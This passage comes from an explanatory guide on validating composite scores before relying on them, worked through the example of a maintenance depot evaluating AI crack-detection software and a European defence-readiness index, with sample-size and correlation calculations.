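
The office could use the score to decide which product to try, or to decide whether unflagged parts may skip inspection. The second decision needs much stronger evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with which assumptions. The office therefore writes its claim down:

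*Version 3.1 of product P, used with this depot's cameras, dye and staff, flags at least 90% of parts with a surface crack 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) or longer, and at most 10% of sound parts.*

These numbers follow industry custom. According to AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, engineers usually describe an inspection method by the crack length it detects 90% of the time. They schedule repeated inspections to catch a missed crack before it grows dangerous, so they need to know how large a flaw the method can miss in the field. The handbook gives the limit for dye inspection by hand as roughly 0.075 to 0.1 inches, for well-trained inspectors in good conditions. An inspection score of 88 doesn't include a crack length, so it cannot support the claim by itself.

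### List what would make the claim false

The office should write this list before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain the bad ones away. The claim is false if, for example:

- the product misses more than one in ten cracks of the stated length on the depot's own parts
- it reaches 90% with the laboratory's camera but not with the depot's older ones
- it flags so many sound parts that it exceeds the 10% limit.

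The office also needs to know whether inspectors dismiss correct flags, since the depot gains nothing from a flag that an inspector wrongly overrules.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) offers a systematic way to find gaps in the evidence. The buyer looks for two candidates that have the same scores but call for different decisions. For example, another product might match product P by finding 96% of the laboratory's cracks, but one of the two misses cracks of all lengths equally often, while the other misses mainly short ones. The depot might accept the first and should reject the second. The office needs results by crack length, because no further analysis of the totals can tell the two products apart.

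Mansouri and Arai tried the method on scientific data, including a set of chemical compounds. The results of seven toxicity tests were used to make a decision that depended on an eighth. Among groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% had mixed results on the eighth. A single exception makes a group mixed, however, and following the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds. Running the eighth test wherever the evidence was unclear cut the errors to 0.027%, but more than 99% of compounds needed it. The extra testing was worthwhile only if one test cost less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision cost. A depot's extra test would easily meet that condition if a missed crack could destroy an aircraft.

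### Get the raw results

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot diagnose many of a benchmark's faults from total scores, and that testers routinely discard the detailed results that would reveal those faults. To show that sharing is practical, the project behind the paper published more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. Publishing detailed results can expose test questions to developers, but a laboratory can avoid this by showing the results to a buyer privately. The depot should ask for one row per photograph, listing the part, crack length, camera and the product's answer.

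In the invented example, Product P flagged 480 of 500 photographs of cracked parts, but the photographs show only 50 different cracks, ten times each.

| Crack length | Different cracks | Photographs | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 inches | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Over 0.2 inches | 40 | 400 | 400 |

Repeated inspections of one crack are not independent, so the sample size is the number of different cracks, as AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* emphasises. If the product missed the same two short cracks in all their photographs, it found eight of the ten cracks, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 44% to 97%.

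### Check coverage, repeatability, structure and weights

To check coverage, the office draws up a grid of the part types, crack lengths and cameras it works with, and counts the laboratory's cracks in each cell. If a cell is empty, the score provides no evidence about that condition. The product's 90 for "part types supported" may mean only that the software accepts photographs of those parts. For public benchmarks, *BenchBrowser* (2026) offers a quick way to find the test items relevant to a user's stated need, which saves some of this labour.

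A useful repeatability check varies whatever will vary in service. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* describes early tests of an automated system for inspecting engine disks. Testers scanned each set of specimens twice with one probe and once with another. The difference between scans with the same probe was negligible compared with the effect of changing and recalibrating the probe, so they later used a different probe for each of the three scans. The depot could photograph the same parts with several cameras and have different workers apply the dye.

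Internal structure matters when a component averages several measures of one thing, because those measures should correlate. The four components of the inspection score need not correlate, but the score for ease of use might average six survey questions that should. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) applied this check to a nine-part assessment of how AI models work through problems. Another AI model answers six questions for each part, and the researchers used Cronbach's alpha to measure how well the answers agreed. A common minimum for alpha is 0.7. In the first full run, alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.95 across the nine parts. After seven rounds of revision, it was at least 0.77 for every part.

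The same project shows the limits of the check. In an early batch, the part on tool use had an alpha of 0.76, even though it penalised models for not using tools that the experimenters had withheld. In the final figures, the questions give consistent results, partly because the researchers rewrote the ones that didn't, but this consistency is not evidence that the scores predict how a model performs in use.

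In the last desk check, the buyer varies the weights. If the other components share the remaining weight equally, Product P stays ahead of Q unless ease of use gets more than 46%. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to changes in the weights, but this is not evidence of whether P finds short cracks.

### Test whether the score predicts results in use

The US military has neglected this step with related technology. In 2022, GAO reviewed predictive maintenance, which uses sensors and data analysis to decide when equipment needs work. Airforce Technology reported that GAO found a gap in how the services evaluated it.

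Suppose the laboratory does have some field evidence. Across ten inspection products, the inspection score has a correlation of 0.6 with the share of cracks found in customers' depots. This sounds like good support for the score, but ten products are very few. To find the uncertainty, one converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is approximately normal (Fisher's transformation):

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)) = 0.693

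Standard error = 1 / √(10 − 3) = 0.378

95% interval for z = 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.378 = −0.048 to 1.434

The interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89 when converted back into correlations, so based on this study, the score could predict field results very well or not at all.

| Products in the study | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

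Few markets contain 100 comparable products. A programme office with three bidders cannot calculate an interval, because the formula would divide by zero. The calculation also assumes that the products are a fair sample of the market and that all the customers counted cracks in the same way.

The depot can test its own claim about product P without validating the score across the whole market, and each crack then counts as one observation. According to AFGROW, finding 29 out of 29 different cracks of the chosen length gives 95% confidence in a detection rate of at least 90%, by the same logic as the zero-failure rule. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* says that NASA uses tests at a fixed crack length to qualify vendors' inspections, while the Air Force prefers to estimate how detection improves as cracks get longer. For the Air Force's method with yes-or-no results,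 the handbook recommends at least 60 cracks and at least twice as many uncracked sites.

The test with 29 cracks often fails good products. A product that finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. With 61 cracks, the depot could allow two misses at the same level of confidence, and that product's chance of passing would rise to 41%. The office must choose the number of cracks before the test. If the product misses one crack out of 29, the depot cannot run the same specimens again and count the two runs as a test of 58 cracks.

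Specimens are expensive and may not resemble parts that have cracked in service, so the office should follow this test with a shadow trial, in which the software runs in the background while inspectors continue to examine every part. If 2% of parts have a crack of the stated length, the trial needs about 3,000 parts to include 60 cracked ones. The inspectors will miss some cracks too, so a random sample of the parts that both they and the software passed should be rechecked with a more sensitive method.

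The depot should also measure how well its inspectors do without the software. A 1970s Air Force study known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel" showed that inspection at the service's own facilities needed to be more reliable. In later field studies, inspectors trained at the Air Force's inspection school typically did better, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nondestructive inspection team strives to increase reliability*. A product that finds 88% of cracks would fall short of the depot's claim but might still do better than some inspectors.

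### Set an expiry date

Once unflagged parts skip inspection, the depot no longer finds out about most of the cracks the product misses. Suppose the depot handles 10,000 parts a year, 200 of them cracked, and the product misses 20. If inspectors recheck a random tenth of the unflagged parts, they will find about two of those 20, too few to reveal a gradual decline in the product's accuracy. The office might therefore let the validation expire after 12 months unless the depot repeats the test with known cracks.

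Some changes should void the result sooner. A U.S. Air Force bulletin already requires validation of new or modified procedures for inspecting the structure of its aircraft. The office could write the following into the contract for the AI tool.

| Change | What the depot repeats before relying on the tool again |
|---|---|
| New software version or flagging threshold | The test with known cracked and sound parts |
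| New camera, lamp or dye | The same test with the new equipment |
| New part type or alloy | A separate test on that part or alloy |
| New instructions for inspectors | The trial of how inspectors respond to flags |
| New formula for the inspection score | Any comparison of products that used the score |

### Validation without an agreed criterion

The depot can check a score against a count of cracks, but buyers of many other things have no such outcome to use. The index in *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2026) also lacks one. It scores 28 European members of NATO on their capacity to turn economic and industrial resources into sustained military capability. It does not measure how well their forces would fight. The score is the unweighted average of four components: macroeconomic capacity, supply chain resilience, defence industry, and logistics. Germany scores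 highest, at 0.759 out of 1, and Montenegro lowest, at 0.471.

There is no accepted measure of this capacity, so Kancs checked whether the index and three of its components correlate as expected with independent statistics. The table gives the main results, with the sign reversed for industrial competitiveness, where rank 1 is best.

| Part of the index | Independent measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
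| Whole index | Industrial competitiveness | 0.88 |
| Whole index | Commercial logistics | 0.70 |
| Whole index | Innovation | 0.70 |
| Defence industry | Industrial competitiveness | 0.91 |
| Defence industry | Revenue of major arms companies | 0.66 |
| Defence industry | Manufacturing as a share of the economy | 0.32 |
| Logistics | Commercial logistics | 0.09 |
| Supply-chain resilience | Integration in European goods trade | −0.26 |

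The results for defence industry are good evidence that this component reflects industrial strength. Its weaker correlation with manufacturing's share of the economy suggests that it measures more than the amount of manufacturing.

The correlations for the whole index are harder to interpret. The index correlates at 0.70 with commercial logistics, although its own logistics component barely correlates with that measure. The agreement must come mainly from the other components, perhaps because countries with strong industries also tend to have good ports and railways. Advanced economies tend to score well on all three measures in the first rows, so an index of general prosperity might have correlated with them just as well. Kancs does not compare the index with national income.

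High correlations for the whole index also provide almost no support for the supply-chain component. Its scores range only from 0.718 to 0.829, so with a weight of a quarter it can move two countries' index scores apart by at most 0.03 points. The component correlated with the trade measure in the opposite direction from expected. Kancs reports this, notes that the trade and logistics measures are imperfect comparators, and calls the validation of both components unresolved.

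Small samples are a problem here too. Among the nine countries with revenue from the world's 100 largest arms companies, the defence industry component had a correlation of 0.68 with that revenue, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.93 by the calculation above.

A defence ministry could reasonably use the index to decide which industrial bottlenecks to investigate, but not to conclude that Germany would replace lost equipment faster than France, which scores 0.749. Kancs proposes tracking procurement, production and deliveries over time, which would eventually provide outcomes for testing the index.

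### Alternatives to a composite

A buyer who finds too little support for a composite score still needs a way to choose, and the main alternatives also have drawbacks.

| Alternative | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of separate scores | Officials have to read and weigh every score | They add the scores up informally, with weights nobody has recorded |
| Minimum requirements, then a trade-off | Each minimum needs a justification and a precise test | Random error rejects a good product or admits a bad one |
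| Worst-component rule | Every component needs a comparable scale | One noisy or trivial component decides the result |
| Written assurance argument | Experts need time and access to the vendor's data | The author leaves out an awkward assumption |

Whether a product near the cut-off meets a minimum requirement depends heavily on luck. Suppose the depot accepts a product that finds at least 90 of 100 different cracks. A product that truly finds 92% of cracks will fail 18% of the time, and one that truly finds 88% will pass 33% of the time. If the depot sets four such requirements and a product's true rate is 92% on each, it will fail at least one of them more than half the time, assuming independent errors.

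Measurement guidance from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) recommends choosing the acceptance limit by weighing the consequences of the two kinds of mistake. This limit can differ from the requirement. If the depot demanded 94 cracks out of 100, the 88% product would pass only 4% of the time, but the 92% product would fail 70% of the time. The guidance also mentions measuring again as an option. The depot could announce in advance that any product scoring from 90 to 93 will get a second test on new cracks. Retesting costs more, but the depot would reject fewer good products.

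Random error tends to lower a worst-component score, and it may have lowered the Navy's calculated readiness levels in this way. Suppose one product has a true score of 85 on all four components, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its lowest measured score will average about 82. For a rival product with true scores of 83, 95, 95 and 95, the lowest measured score will average about 83, so the rival will usually rank higher even though its weakest component is worse. A worst-component score is therefore more useful for flagging a component to examine closely than for ranking similar products.

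A written assurance argument, like the safety case for a driverless car, can explain why results on specimens should carry over to parts from service. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example for an AI system that reviews tenders, where nobody can be certain of the right rating. The argument uses 200 synthetic tenders to compare the agreement between AI and human reviewers with the agreement between humans. The difference is 2.8%, within a tolerance of 5%. A critic can see each step and ask why 5% is acceptable or whether synthetic tenders resemble real ones. But if the human reviewers share a mistaken idea of a good bid, an AI system that copies them will pass.

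It makes most sense for the depot to set a minimum for crack detection, with a margin for error, and then trade off price, false flags and ease of use among the products that pass. It can record its reasons and evidence in a short assurance argument. The depot can still use the inspection score to decide which products to test first.

### When time or secrecy prevents validation

If the depot needs help next month, it can change how it uses the software instead of lowering its standard of evidence. Inspectors would still examine every part, and a flag would only trigger a second look. A crack that the software misses would leave the depot no worse off, as long as inspectors do not become careless with unflagged parts. Supervisors can test for carelessness by slipping parts with known cracks into the line. This use saves no labour, and false flags add some, but the depot collects data for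 a shadow trial from the first day.

A shortage of specimens is sometimes manageable. NASA has a guide for inspecting critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft when fewer than 29 flawed specimens are available. It applies only to methods that record the strength of a signal, such as ultrasound, because a measured strength contains more information than a yes-or-no result. The depot should ask the vendor for the numerical output behind each flag. Before using NASA's approach, it would still have to show that this output rises with crack length.

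A test is often possible even when secrecy prevents publication. The vendor can install the software at the depot, where cleared staff run it on parts that the vendor never sees. Buyers with the right clearance can then see the number of trials and misses and the test conditions. Buyers who cannot see these results should treat the score as untested for their purpose, because they cannot infer what the evidence contains from the reason for withholding it, even if the reason is good.

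Sometimes an office can neither test the software nor keep full inspections going, for instance when a war leaves it with too few inspectors. An official with authority to accept the risk should then sign a record of the untested claim, the aircraft and crews at risk, and the data the depot will collect. The permission should expire quickly, perhaps after 90 days. Full inspection should then resume unless the official renews the permission, so that an emergency measure does not become permanent without review.
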